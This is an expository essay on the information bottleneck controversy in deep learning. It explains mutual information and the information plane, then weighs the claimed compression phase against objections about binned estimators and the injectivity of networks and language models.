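# The information bottleneck controversy and what it means for information-theoretic claims about neural networks

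## Mutual information, the information bottleneck and the information plane

The information bottleneck controversy is a dispute about what happens inside a neural network as it trains. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks first fit their labels and then spend most of training discarding information about their inputs. They called this discarding compression and argued that it is largely why the networks do well on new data. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, replied that none of this holds in general. They found that compression depended on the neurons' activation function, and that the measured quantity was finite only because of assumptions made to compute it. The evidence for a compression phase is still inconclusive, according to Nothnagel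 and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, report the same two phases in the training of large language models. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want claims of emergence to rest on measured synergy, which is information about an outcome that is available only from several parts of a system together. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) presents such measurements for several models. Synergy is a component of mutual information, the quantity on both axes of the 2017 plots, so anyone who measures it in a language model has reason to know what may have gone wrong with those plots.

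### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. (Natural logarithms give nats instead.) A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, two fair tosses have 2 bits, and a toss with a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows T. Mutual information is the difference that knowing T makes:

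I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = H(T) − H(T|X).

It is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Suppose an input X consists of two fair coin tosses, A and B. Its four values are equally likely, so H(X) is 2 bits. If the representation T is a copy of A, knowing T leaves B unknown, so H(X|T) is 1 bit and I(X;T) is 1 bit. If the copy is instead reversed with probability 0.1, knowing X still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about T, and I(X;T) falls to 0.53 bits.

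How useful the reliable copy is for prediction depends on the label Y. I(T;Y) is 1 bit if Y is A and zero if Y is B. It is also zero if Y records whether the two tosses agree, even though A and B together determine that label. Synergy measures are designed to detect cases like this last one.

When T is an exact function of X, as the copy of A is, knowing X leaves no uncertainty about T, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T). Measuring how much a layer retains about its input then means measuring how varied the layer's outputs are.

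### Networks and their training

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the products and passes the sum z through a fixed activation function. Two such functions matter here. The hyperbolic tangent,

tanh(z) = (e^z − e^−z) / (e^z + e^−z),

is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. It is nearly straight around zero and nearly flat at both ends, so that sums of 5 and of 10 produce almost the same activation. A neuron working in the flat parts is saturated. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z): positive sums pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. It is flat on one side only and has no upper limit. Because all negative sums end up at the same value, a ReLU has no inverse, which is one of the reasons that Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi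 (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, give for the limits on recovering a layer's input from its output.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on labelled examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, computes how the error on a small random batch of examples would change with each weight, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Each step depends on which examples are in the batch, so the path through the possible weights is noisy. One pass through the training examples is an epoch. Generalization is success on examples from outside the training set. A network that does well on its training examples and badly on new ones has overfitted.

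Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby treated the activations of a whole layer as a single variable T. This let them describe each layer with two numbers, I(X;T) and I(T;Y), without analyzing individual neurons.

### Two properties of mutual information

The case for describing layers this way rests on two theorems. The first is that mutual information stays the same when a one-to-one, and therefore reversible, function is applied to one of the variables. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give this as part of a more general rule that applying any function to one variable can never raise its mutual information with another. In the coin example, T could be 100A + 7 instead of A and would still share 1 bit with the input. Two layers can therefore be compared on one scale even if their neurons look entirely different.

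Because mutual information does not depend on form, it cannot by itself distinguish a simple rule from one with no discernible pattern, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged. Randomly shuffling the input patterns can turn the first into the second without changing the mutual information between input and label. Their theory therefore included a little noise in the rule from the start, so that the probability of a label depends on how close an input lies to the boundary between classes.

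The other theorem is the data processing inequality, by which no processing step can add information about the original input. Suppose layer 1 has activations T₁ and layer 2 computes T₂ from them. The information that both layers together have about X can be split up in two ways:

I(X;T₁) + I(X;T₂|T₁) = I(X;T₂) + I(X;T₁|T₂).

Layer 2 receives the input only through layer 1, so once T₁ is known, T₂ adds nothing about X, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂). Similar reasoning gives I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) for the label. A deep layer makes the label easier to read off, but any information it has about the label was already in the input. These inequalities compare layers at one moment, so a given layer can still gain or lose information as the weights change between epochs.

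### The bottleneck objective

The information bottleneck is older than deep learning's successes. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of relevant information. A speech recording contains far more information than a transcript of it, and which part of the recording is relevant depends on whether one wants the words or the identity of the speaker. They let a second variable Y settle what is relevant, and looked for the representation T of X that minimizes

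I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The search covers every rule, deterministic or random, for assigning a value of T to each value of X. The parameter β sets the trade-off, with one more bit about the label offsetting β more bits about the input. At β = 0 only compression matters, and the best representation maps every input to a single point. As β grows, the best representation keeps finer distinctions between inputs, provided those distinctions are informative about Y. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, formulate the same problem as minimizing I(X;T) while keeping I(T;Y) at or above a chosen level.

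With the two coins and the label Y = A, the objective is 0 for a constant T, 1 − β for a copy of A, and 2 − β for a copy of both tosses. The constant minimizes the objective when β is below 1, and the copy of A minimizes it when β is above 1. Copying both tosses is never best, because including B adds a bit of information about the input and none about the label. Suppose instead that the label has two parts, A and an unreliable copy of B that is wrong 11 percent of the time and so shares about half a bit with B. Among representations that keep or drop whole tosses, adding B to a copy of A now adds one bit about the input and about half a bit about the label, which lowers the objective once β exceeds about 2.

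Tishby and colleagues also derived the form that any optimal rule must have:

p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]).

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and positive when they differ. The formula depends on the input x only through p(y|x), the label probabilities given that input. Two photographs with the same label probabilities are therefore treated the same way, even if they look very different.

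Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the idea to deep networks in 2015, proposing that a good layer should keep the information needed to predict the label and as little else as possible. Ordinary training penalizes errors but does not explicitly reward a small I(X;T), which is why Goldfeld and Polyanskiy call the reported compression striking.

### The information plane

The information plane plots each representation T as a point, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. With the two coins and Y = A, a constant is at (0, 0), a copy of B at (1, 0), a copy of A at (1, 1) and a copy of both tosses at (2, 1). The data processing inequality implies that no point can lie above the diagonal or higher than I(X;Y), because T gets all its information about the label from the input. The highest attainable point for each value of I(X;T) lies on the information curve, which in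 this example follows the diagonal to (1, 1) and is then flat. Where the curve is smooth, its slope is 1/β.

A network with six hidden layers appears as six points on the information plane. The path connecting them in order from the input can go left and down but never right or up. If the input is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns, the horizontal axis ends at 12 bits, and if the label has two classes, the vertical axis ends at 1 bit or just below.

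During training, a layer's point rises when the layer gains information about the label, which is called fitting, and moves left when the layer loses information about the input, which is called compression. In the 2017 account, the points rise quickly over a few hundred epochs and then drift left for thousands. When the training set is large, they mostly stay at the same height or rise further during this drift.

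### The quantity, the assumption and the estimator

A value on the horizontal axis of the information plane depends on the quantity being measured, the assumption that makes it finite, and the estimator used to compute it from data. Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from mistaking a problem with one of these for a problem with another.

The distribution of inputs and the network's weights completely determine I(X;T), which can be infinite for continuous activations. Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), approached continuous signals by dividing them into a large but finite number of small regions and then shrinking the regions. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has 3 bits of entropy when sorted into 8 equal bins and 10 bits when sorted into 1,024, and the entropy grows without limit as bins are added. Mutual information can settle at a finite value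 as the bins shrink if noise blurs the relation between input and activation, but it generally does not if the activation is an exact function of a continuous input. In classification, the vertical axis, I(T;Y), is always finite because it cannot exceed the entropy of a label with finitely many classes.

The assumption is whatever makes the horizontal value finite. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each activation into one of 30 bins. Another way is to add noise only in the analysis, by studying T = h + Z, where h is the actual activation and Z is random with standard deviation σ. The information is high when σ is small relative to the distances between activations, because the inputs stay distinguishable, and it falls as σ grows and they blur together. Neither the bins nor this noise is part of the network's operation. The network itself can also be changed so that neither is needed. *Estimating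 Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes noise part of how every hidden neuron operates, and Nothnagel and Geiger trained networks whose hidden activations are only ever 0 or 1.

Binning activations, or adding noise to them only for the calculation, can make the measured information violate both the data processing inequality and invariance under invertible transformations. Suppose four equally likely inputs produce the activations 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in one layer, and the next layer multiplies them by ten. Each layer distinguishes all four inputs, so each has 2 bits of information about the input. But if the activations are sorted into bins one unit wide, starting from zero, the earlier layer has 0 bits and the later one has 2. An invertible step has changed the measured information, and the later layer appears to have gained information about the input. Saxe and colleagues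 make the same point about added noise. For the data processing inequality to hold between noisy layers, the noise in one layer must pass into the next. It does so when it is part of the network, but not when it is added only in the calculation.

The estimator is the procedure that turns a finite sample into a number. The simplest is the plug-in estimator, which counts how often each pattern of activations occurs and puts those frequencies into the entropy formula. It can fail even when the quantity is finite and no assumption is in question. Nothnagel and Geiger drew 1,000 samples of random binary patterns with 1 to 20 digits, for which they could calculate the true entropy. A pattern of 20 fair digits has an entropy of 20 bits. The estimates began to fall short at around seven or eight digits and then levelled off near log₂ 1,000, just under 10 bits. By that stage almost every sample is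 a different pattern with a frequency of one in a thousand, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the sample size.

More data or a better estimator would fix that failure, but not the problem of an arbitrary choice of bins. Saxe and colleagues write that the compression they traced to the activation function is "not simply a question of finding more accurate mutual information estimation techniques". *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), a review of some twenty such studies, concludes that information planes made with different estimators show different things even though their axes have the same labels, so two studies that disagree about compression may not be contradicting each other.

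## The claim that training has a fitting phase and a compression phase

The compression claim began as an argument about sample size, two years before its proponents reported any compression. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed comparing every layer, not only the output, with the bottleneck limit. Moving from early to late layers would correspond to lowering β, so that each layer keeps fewer and coarser distinctions than the one before it.

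Their case for compression rests on the fact that a network learns from a finite sample. Some of the information that a representation seems to have about the label in n training examples may be luck. A theorem that Tishby had proved earlier with Ohad Shamir and Sivan Sabato limits the discrepancy to a quantity of the order of

K|Y| / √n,

where K is the number of values the representation can take and |Y| is the number of classes. Tishby and Zaslavsky replaced K with 2^I(X;T), the effective number of values when the representation keeps I(X;T) bits about the input. Take two classes and 10,000 examples, and ignore the constant factor. A representation with 12 bits has 4,096 effective values, and the limit is about 82 bits, which is useless for a label that has only 1 bit. A representation with 3 bits has 8 effective values, and the limit is 0.16 bits.

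They concluded, "Compression is thus necessary for generalization." This claim is stronger than the theorem supports. Compression is necessary for this particular guarantee, but a network without the guarantee may still do well on new data.

Tishby and Zaslavsky's 2015 paper does not describe a fitting phase or a compression phase, although Conklin and colleagues credit it with both. Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to believe that existing training algorithms would reach the optimum for a finite sample, and they hoped for new algorithms based on the bottleneck conditions. In 2017, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that ordinary stochastic gradient descent seemed to bring the layers close to the bottleneck limit without such algorithms, which was surprising even under the theory.

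### The experiment

They chose a problem small enough to go through every possible input. Each input has 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns. The label depends only on properties of a pattern that stay the same when the sphere is rotated. These properties sort the patterns into 64 groups, and all patterns in a group have the same label probabilities. Specifying a pattern's group takes at most 6 bits (log₂ 64), so at least half of the input's 12 bits of information are irrelevant to the label.

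To produce the labels, they computed a number from each pattern, subtracted a threshold that made the two classes about equally common, and passed the result through a steep S-shaped function to get the probability of label 1. This makes the labels slightly noisy, and I(X;Y) is about 0.99 bits.

The networks were fully connected, with tanh activations in the hidden layers and a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, at the output. The authors trained them by stochastic gradient descent with no penalty on large weights or complicated representations. The main text gives the layer widths as 12-10-7-5-4-3-2, but the caption to the plot of the training paths gives 12-10-8-6-4-2-1, counting the input. A network with the second set of widths has 282 connections, the number given in Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017), so the caption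 is probably right for that plot.

The training sets contained 5, 45 or 85 percent of the patterns (about 205, 1,840 or 3,480). The 50 networks trained at each size each had their own random initial weights and random selection of patterns.

To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 for each neuron and treated the combination of bins across a layer as the value of T. They counted these combinations over all 4,096 input patterns, which avoids the plug-in estimator's sampling error on small samples. The information values still depend on the choice of bins.

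The authors also calculate I(T;Y) over all the patterns, so they read it as a measure of generalization. This is fair for the networks trained on 5 percent of the patterns, because most of the patterns were not in their training set, but less so for those trained on 85 percent, because most of the patterns were.

### What the information plane showed

Before training, the first hidden layer already had most of the information about both input and label, since even random weights leave most patterns distinguishable. The deeper layers had much less. The fitting phase lasted a few hundred epochs and was followed by thousands of epochs of compression. By epoch 9,000, the layers had much less information about the input than at epoch 400. Both phases appeared with all three sizes of training set.

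The 50 networks took similar paths and ended at nearby points, despite their different starting weights. In the trained networks, the weights leading into different neurons of a layer were almost uncorrelated. The paper concludes that a great many different networks do essentially equally well, and that interpreting single weights or neurons in them is meaningless.

The fitting phase is easy to explain. The training loss, cross-entropy, penalizes a low probability for the correct label, and lowering the loss raises I(T;Y). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby considered the compression phase the surprising one. It did not come from shrinking weights, because the weights had grown considerably.

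When the networks were trained on 85 percent of the patterns, their layers kept gaining information about the labels as they compressed the inputs, but when they were trained on 5 percent, the layers lost much of that information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described this loss as overfitting to the noise in a small sample, blamed it largely on the compression phase, and noted that stopping training early would avoid it. A fall in I(X;T) therefore accompanied better predictions in one case and worse predictions in the other, which is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that compression makes networks generalize. At most, compression helps when there are enough data to determine which distinctions between inputs matter.

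Another experiment, which varied the training set from 3 to 85 percent of the data, supports the same conclusion. More data hardly changed the final position of the first layers, but the deeper layers ended with more information about the label. The middle layers also ended with more information about the input. With a larger sample, more of the details in a pattern prove useful, and the network discards fewer of them.

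### From drift to diffusion

The proposed explanation of the compression phase starts from the randomness of the training batches. Each batch gives a gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each weight. For each layer, the authors compared the size of the average gradient with the standard deviation of the gradients across batches.

At first the average gradient is much larger than the standard deviation across batches. The batches all push the weights in roughly the same direction, the error drops quickly, and I(T;Y) rises. The authors called this drift. At about epoch 350, the standard deviation becomes larger than the average. The training error has nearly stopped falling, so the average gradient is small, and most of each step depends on which examples happen to be in the batch. They called this diffusion, and it began at about the point where the paths on the information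 plane turned left.

During diffusion, the weights change randomly, while the gradient counteracts any change that would noticeably increase the training error. Quanta Magazine illustrates the idea with photographs of dogs, where some photographs happen to show houses in the background. Some batches strengthen the connection between houses and dogs, others weaken it, and the network eventually loses the connection.

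The formal version of the argument uses the Fokker–Planck equation from statistical physics, which describes how the probabilities of different positions change as something diffuses. If the weights diffuse for long enough, their distribution should approach the one with the highest entropy that the limit on training error allows. The authors then wrote that this maximizes H(X|T). Since H(X) stays at 12 bits, I(X;T) must then fall.

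The weak step in the argument is the one from the entropy of the weights to H(X|T), which the 2017 paper asserts without deriving. The entropy of the weights measures uncertainty about which network training will produce, while H(X|T) measures uncertainty about which input produced a given activation in one network whose weights are already fixed. A large entropy of the weights does not by itself imply a large H(X|T).

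A derivation came later, in work with Amichai Painsky that forms a chapter of Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis. It splits the weights during diffusion into w\*, their values at the end of the drift phase, and δw, everything the random walk has added since. The sum that reaches a neuron in the next layer is then w\*·T + δw·T. If the first part is a signal and the second is independent Gaussian noise, the information that gets through is at most

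½ log₂(1 + S/N)

bits for each direction in the space of activations, where S and N are the variances of the signal and the noise. A ratio of 15 allows 2 bits, and a ratio of 3 allows 1 bit. As the weights wander, N grows in the directions that do not affect the loss, and the limit falls. The argument makes no use of the shape of the activation function, so if it is right, compression should occur with ReLUs as well as with tanh.

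The calculation, however, depends on treating δw·T as noise. In any one trained network, δw is a fixed set of numbers, and δw·T is an exact function of the same activations that make up the signal. It may be statistically independent of w\*·T in a very wide layer, as the thesis argues, but it still carries information about T, which the calculation leaves out. The result is also an upper limit, so the actual information could stay the same while the limit falls.

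Shwartz-Ziv gives one piece of direct evidence that the two transitions are linked. Changing the batch size shifted the onset of compression and the change in the gradients by corresponding amounts. Saxe and colleagues, however, obtained similar compression without random batches.

### Why more layers would help

The random walk also gave the authors an account of why deep networks train faster than shallow ones. In ordinary diffusion the variance grows in proportion to time, and the entropy therefore grows only with the logarithm of time. Raising the entropy by an amount ΔS takes a time that increases exponentially with ΔS. If K layers share the work, each one has to compress only what the previous layer passes on, and

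exp(ΔS₁ + … + ΔS_K) ≫ exp(ΔS₁) + … + exp(ΔS_K).

A single layer that adds 6 nats of entropy takes about 403 units of time (e⁶). Three layers that add 2 nats each take about 22 units in total (3e²), even if they work one after another. If each layer adds a similar amount of entropy, the time saved grows exponentially with the number of layers.

To test this, the authors trained networks with one to six hidden layers. The network with one hidden layer had not reached a high I(T;Y) after 10,000 epochs, while the output of the network with six had all the relevant information within 400. The layers nearest the output compressed before the earlier ones, and faster.

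Depth helped a lot in this experiment, but the result does not show that diffusion was the reason. Diffusion began at about epoch 350 in the main experiment. If the timing was similar here, the six-layer network had learned almost everything about the label before there was much diffusion for the extra layers to shorten.

The revised version of the paper, which the thesis reprints, replaces the original exponential claim with a power law. The time to reach 98 percent accuracy falls by a factor of K^(1/α), where K is the number of layers and the fitted α is 0.55, so five layers would be about 19 times as fast as one. The work with Painsky predicts a factor of at least K², and an exponential gain only if the diffusion is "ultra-slow", meaning that the distance the weights travel grows with the logarithm of time.

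### The test against the bottleneck bound

The most ambitious claim was that the trained layers lie almost on the information curve, the best trade-off any representation could achieve. This curve could be calculated because the labels came from a rule made for the experiment.

Their test used the formula for an optimal representation, in which the probability of assigning an input x to a value t depends on how closely p(y|x) matches p(y|t). For each trained layer, they took the label probabilities p(y|t) from the binned activations, put them into the formula, and computed the optimal assignment of inputs for various values of β. They then chose the β for which the optimal assignment was closest, on average, to the layer's actual one. The layers fell close to the curve. The slope of the curve at each layer's position also matched 1/β for the β chosen for that layer, and β decreased from the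 early layers to the late ones, as the 2015 proposal had suggested.

The agreement in slope is the stronger evidence, because fitting β to the assignments does not guarantee it. The match can only be approximate, however, because with noisy labels and a finite β, the formula gives each input some chance of going to every value of t in use, whereas a trained network with binned activations sends each input to exactly one. Tishby and Zaslavsky had noted that getting closer to the limit requires random mappings between layers. The test also takes both p(t|x) and p(y|t) from the 30 bins, so its finding that the layers lie near the curve applies to their binned versions.

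### Why the theory needs noise

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby devoted a section of their paper to what they called the crucial role of noise, meaning uncertainty about labels near the boundary between classes. Without this noise, a representation needs exactly 1 bit to determine which of two equally common classes an input belongs to, however complicated the boundary is.

With noisy labels, a representation has to separate more of the inputs near the boundary to predict well. The smallest I(X;T) that achieves a given I(T;Y) can then measure the rule's complexity.

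Even with noisy labels, each hidden layer is still an exact function of the input. The later work with Painsky gives the fullest defence on this point. The authors argue there that real computers store activations with limited precision and that a saturated neuron can give the same stored value for different inputs, so a network that is deterministic in theory may still lose information between layers. They add that in large networks the diffusion of the weights makes the mapping effectively random. The argument about precision is sound, but a computer's rounding is far finer than 30 bins between −1 and 1, so a measurement with those bins does not show how much information the hardware's rounding loses.

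### From a small network to a general claim

The authors said in 2017 that measuring information in large, realistic problems was beyond the scope of their work, but they were convinced that their findings were general and expected the transition between the phases to be sharper in larger networks. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they measured only the gradients, which again went from drift to diffusion. They presented no information plane for MNIST and said that the result should be verified on larger problems. Conklin and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the 2017 paper confirmed the two phases in networks trained on MNIST.

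The claim soon became broader. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote to Tishby after watching a recorded talk that the idea might be "the answer to a really major puzzle". By September 2017, according to Quanta Magazine, Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv had trained networks with 330,000 connections on MNIST and had found both phases, with a sharper transition between them, and convergence to the bound. "I'm completely convinced now that this is a general phenomenon," Tishby said. In *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, the abstract of a 2018 talk, Tishby called deep networks "provably optimal universal learning machines", but only for problems that are successively refinable, meaning that they can be described coarsely first and in more detail later without any loss of efficiency.

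Shwartz-Ziv later published measurements for MNIST. As in the small experiment, the network used tanh neurons and the information values came from binning. The hidden layers had 500, 250, 100, 50 and 20 neurons, and their information about the input fell once the gradients had become noisy. The thesis also covers ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier with ReLU activations, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gradients again went from drift to diffusion and the upper limit on the information fell, but the network was too large to estimate the information itself.

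## The objection that the measured quantity is infinite or constant

The hidden layers in the 2017 experiment probably lost no information about the input during training, although the diffusion account explains how a layer might. Each activation is an exact function of the input, and tanh is strictly increasing, so two different weighted sums never produce the same activation. Under these conditions, I(X;T) does not change as the network learns. It is infinite if the inputs are continuous, and it equals their entropy, H(X), if there are finitely many.

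### Continuous inputs

Saxe and colleagues had already noted that I(X;T) is infinite when the input and the layer both have continuous distributions. Many ordinary layers do not meet that condition. If a single input feeds two neurons, the pairs of activations lie on a curve, which has no area, so the layer has no probability density on the plane. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved a result that covers such cases too.

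By their theorem, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights, however deep the layer, if two conditions hold. First, at least part of the input's distribution must have a density that is continuous on a closed and bounded region. Second, the activation function must either have a continuous and always positive slope, as tanh does, or change distances only by factors between two fixed positive limits, as leaky ReLU does. Leaky ReLU scales negative sums down instead of setting them to zero. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights, just as a line has zero area in a plane.

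The proof uses the rate at which entropy grows as bins shrink. Dividing every coordinate into bins of width 1/m produces cells, each with some probability p. The quantity −log Σp² is high when two independent draws rarely land in the same cell. The correlation dimension is the limit of its ratio to log m as the bins shrink. For one number spread evenly between 0 and 1, Σp² is 1/m, so the dimension is 1. For N inputs with a continuous density on a bounded region, the dimension is N.

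Multiplying by almost any weight matrix preserves this dimension unless it exceeds the number of neurons in the next layer, in which case it drops to that number. Biases only shift the values, and the activation function changes distances too little to affect the dimension. A layer's dimension is therefore the width of the narrowest layer so far, counting the input, and is never below 1. This means −log Σp² grows without limit as the bins shrink, and so does the ordinary entropy of the binned activations, which is at least as large. Given the input, the binned activations have zero entropy at any bin width, so I(X;T) is infinite. This holds even if only part of the input distribution has a density.

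A network can discard much of its input while I(X;T) remains infinite. For example, a single tanh neuron that receives the sum of two continuous inputs has infinite information about the pair. Yet the pair can't be recovered from the neuron's output, because countless pairs have the same sum. Amjad and Geiger conclude that when I(X;T) is infinite, an estimate made from data "reveals more about the estimator and the dataset" than about the true value.

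### Finitely many inputs

The 2017 experiment had only 4,096 input patterns, so its information values were finite. They were also constant. A neuron in the first hidden layer receives the same sum from two patterns x and x′ only if its weights w satisfy

w · (x − x′) = 0.

In the 12-dimensional space of a first-layer neuron's weights, the weights that give two particular input patterns the same sum form an 11-dimensional plane, which has no volume. There are about 8.4 million pairs of patterns, and their planes together still have no volume. For all other weights, even one neuron produces 4,096 different sums, and tanh keeps them different. The same reasoning then applies to the next layer.

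Every hidden layer therefore has log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits (8.3 nats) of information about the input at every epoch. Each layer also has all the information about the label that the input has, roughly 0.99 bits. On an information plane with exact values, all the layers would stay at the point (12, 0.99) from initialization to the end of training, so the plot would show neither a fitting phase nor a compression phase.

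Any movement in the published plots must then come from the bins. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* shows this by plotting the binned information of the 2017 network over training for several bin widths. The shape of the curves depends heavily on the width, and the curves flatten as the bins shrink. The original 30 bins were each about 0.067 wide. With bins of 0.0001, according to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, all five hidden layers stay at about 8.3 nats in almost every epoch. They add that the binned information of the last hidden layer still falls near the end of training at every width in the figure. Saturation probably explains this, since tanh(5) and tanh(10) differ by only 0.00009 and can fall in the same bin even at a width of 0.0001.

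Binned estimates can also be uninformative because every input falls in its own cell. Geiger describes a ReLU network with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons, trained on MNIST and measured with bins 0.5 wide. The estimate for every layer rose to its maximum, the logarithm of the dataset size. With 10,000 images, that would be 13.3 bits. In a convolutional image classifier, whose layers have very many activations, the estimates stayed near the maximum even with two bins per neuron. Twenty neurons with two bins each allow about a million combinations, far more than there are images. An estimate at the maximum means only that no two images shared a cell.

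### Where the result stops

The theorem does not cover ReLU, which can merge inputs. Amjad and Geiger give the example of two ReLU neurons whose difference is the output:

f(x) = max(0, x − a) − max(0, x − a − b).

This function is zero up to a, rises to b, and is flat from a + b onwards. Suppose half the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and the other half between 0.6 and 1. With a = 0.45 and b = 0.1, the rise falls in the gap between the two groups, so the output takes only two values and carries exactly 1 bit of information about the input. If training moves a to 0.35, some inputs land on the slope and the information becomes infinite. A ReLU network can thus lose information in the strict sense. But as the weights change, the exact value either stays constant or jumps between extremes, so it is of little use for following gradual learning. Gradient descent also cannot minimize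 it, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

In standard 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(z) rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 9. Rounding can therefore also give two inputs identical activations in a heavily saturated layer, but only if every neuron in the layer has the same stored value for both. The near-constant 8.3 nats with bins of 0.0001 suggests that this was rare in the 2017 network, since 32-bit rounding near 1 is more than a thousand times finer than those bins.

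The phrase "almost every choice of weights" leaves a further gap. Training does not pick weights at random, and it might move them towards the exceptions. Recent work on language models has addressed this possibility.

### What a language model keeps of its prompt

A language model processes its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which compute a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token, using only that token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last token.

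Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the map from prompts to last-token states is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts lead to different states. Their proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, real-analytic components (a kind of smooth function), and initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution. The squared distance between the states for two prompts is then a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set without volume, and one example of weights that separate the two prompts rules out the first case. The paper also shows that a gradient descent step cannot map a region with volume to a set without volume, so the result holds after any finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

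They also looked for collisions in six trained models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then reconstructed prompts from hidden states by trying candidate tokens at each position until the state matched. On the small version of GPT-2, this method recovered every token in 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, but it needs the hidden states at all positions. The proof implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work.

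Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to every layer and tests whether it holds under rounding. Llama and Qwen models showed no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. With 4-bit activations, a few prompts collided, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights, rather than the activations, to 4 bits. Von Strauss's formal proof does not cover ReLU, clipped gradients or low-precision training, and developers commonly use the last two.

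The result cannot hold for all long prompts on real hardware, where a hidden state has a finite number of bits. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes up to 17 bits. There are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. Nearly all possible prompts of this length are gibberish, so this does not conflict with the tests on real text.

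For prompts of ordinary length, I(X;T) is therefore equal or very close to H(X) in every layer and throughout training. A reported fall in a language model's information about its prompt must come from the estimator or from a different definition of the quantity. Each layer also contains as much information about any property of the prompt, such as its language or topic, as the prompt itself does, so finding that information in a layer is expected. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output probabilities, which would mean that they also identify the prompt.

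Layers can differ in how easy their information is to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes this distinction for reconstruction, where there is one correct answer and the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently. Mutual information does not measure how hard that answer is to compute.

### Labels that the input fully determines

A separate problem would remain even if everyone agreed on how to measure I(X;T). In *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) studied tasks in which each input has exactly one correct label. Most real training sets fit this description, if only because each input usually occurs once. For these tasks, the information curve follows the diagonal up to (H(Y), H(Y)) and is then flat, as in the two-coin example with Y = A.

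On such a curve, adjusting β no longer gives a range of trade-offs between compression and prediction. For every finite β above 1, the best representation is a copy of the label, at the corner of the curve. At β = 1, all the points on the diagonal are equally good. Without noisy labels, the slope of the curve is either 1 or 0, so the 2017 test against the bound, which gave each layer its own β, depended on having them.

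Lying on the curve also no longer means that a representation is an interesting summary of the input. For example, a rule that outputs the correct label with some probability, and a fixed value otherwise, reaches every point on the diagonal as that probability varies.

The 2015 proposal was that successive layers trade prediction for compression, but if a network makes few errors, its layers can differ in compression but hardly at all in prediction. The network's output has nearly H(Y) bits of information about the label. By the data processing inequality, every earlier layer has at least as much, and none can have more than H(Y). If the labels are only nearly deterministic, with a deviation of ε, the possible difference in prediction is of the order of −ε log ε. For ε = 0.01 this is about 0.07 bits, ignoring a constant factor.

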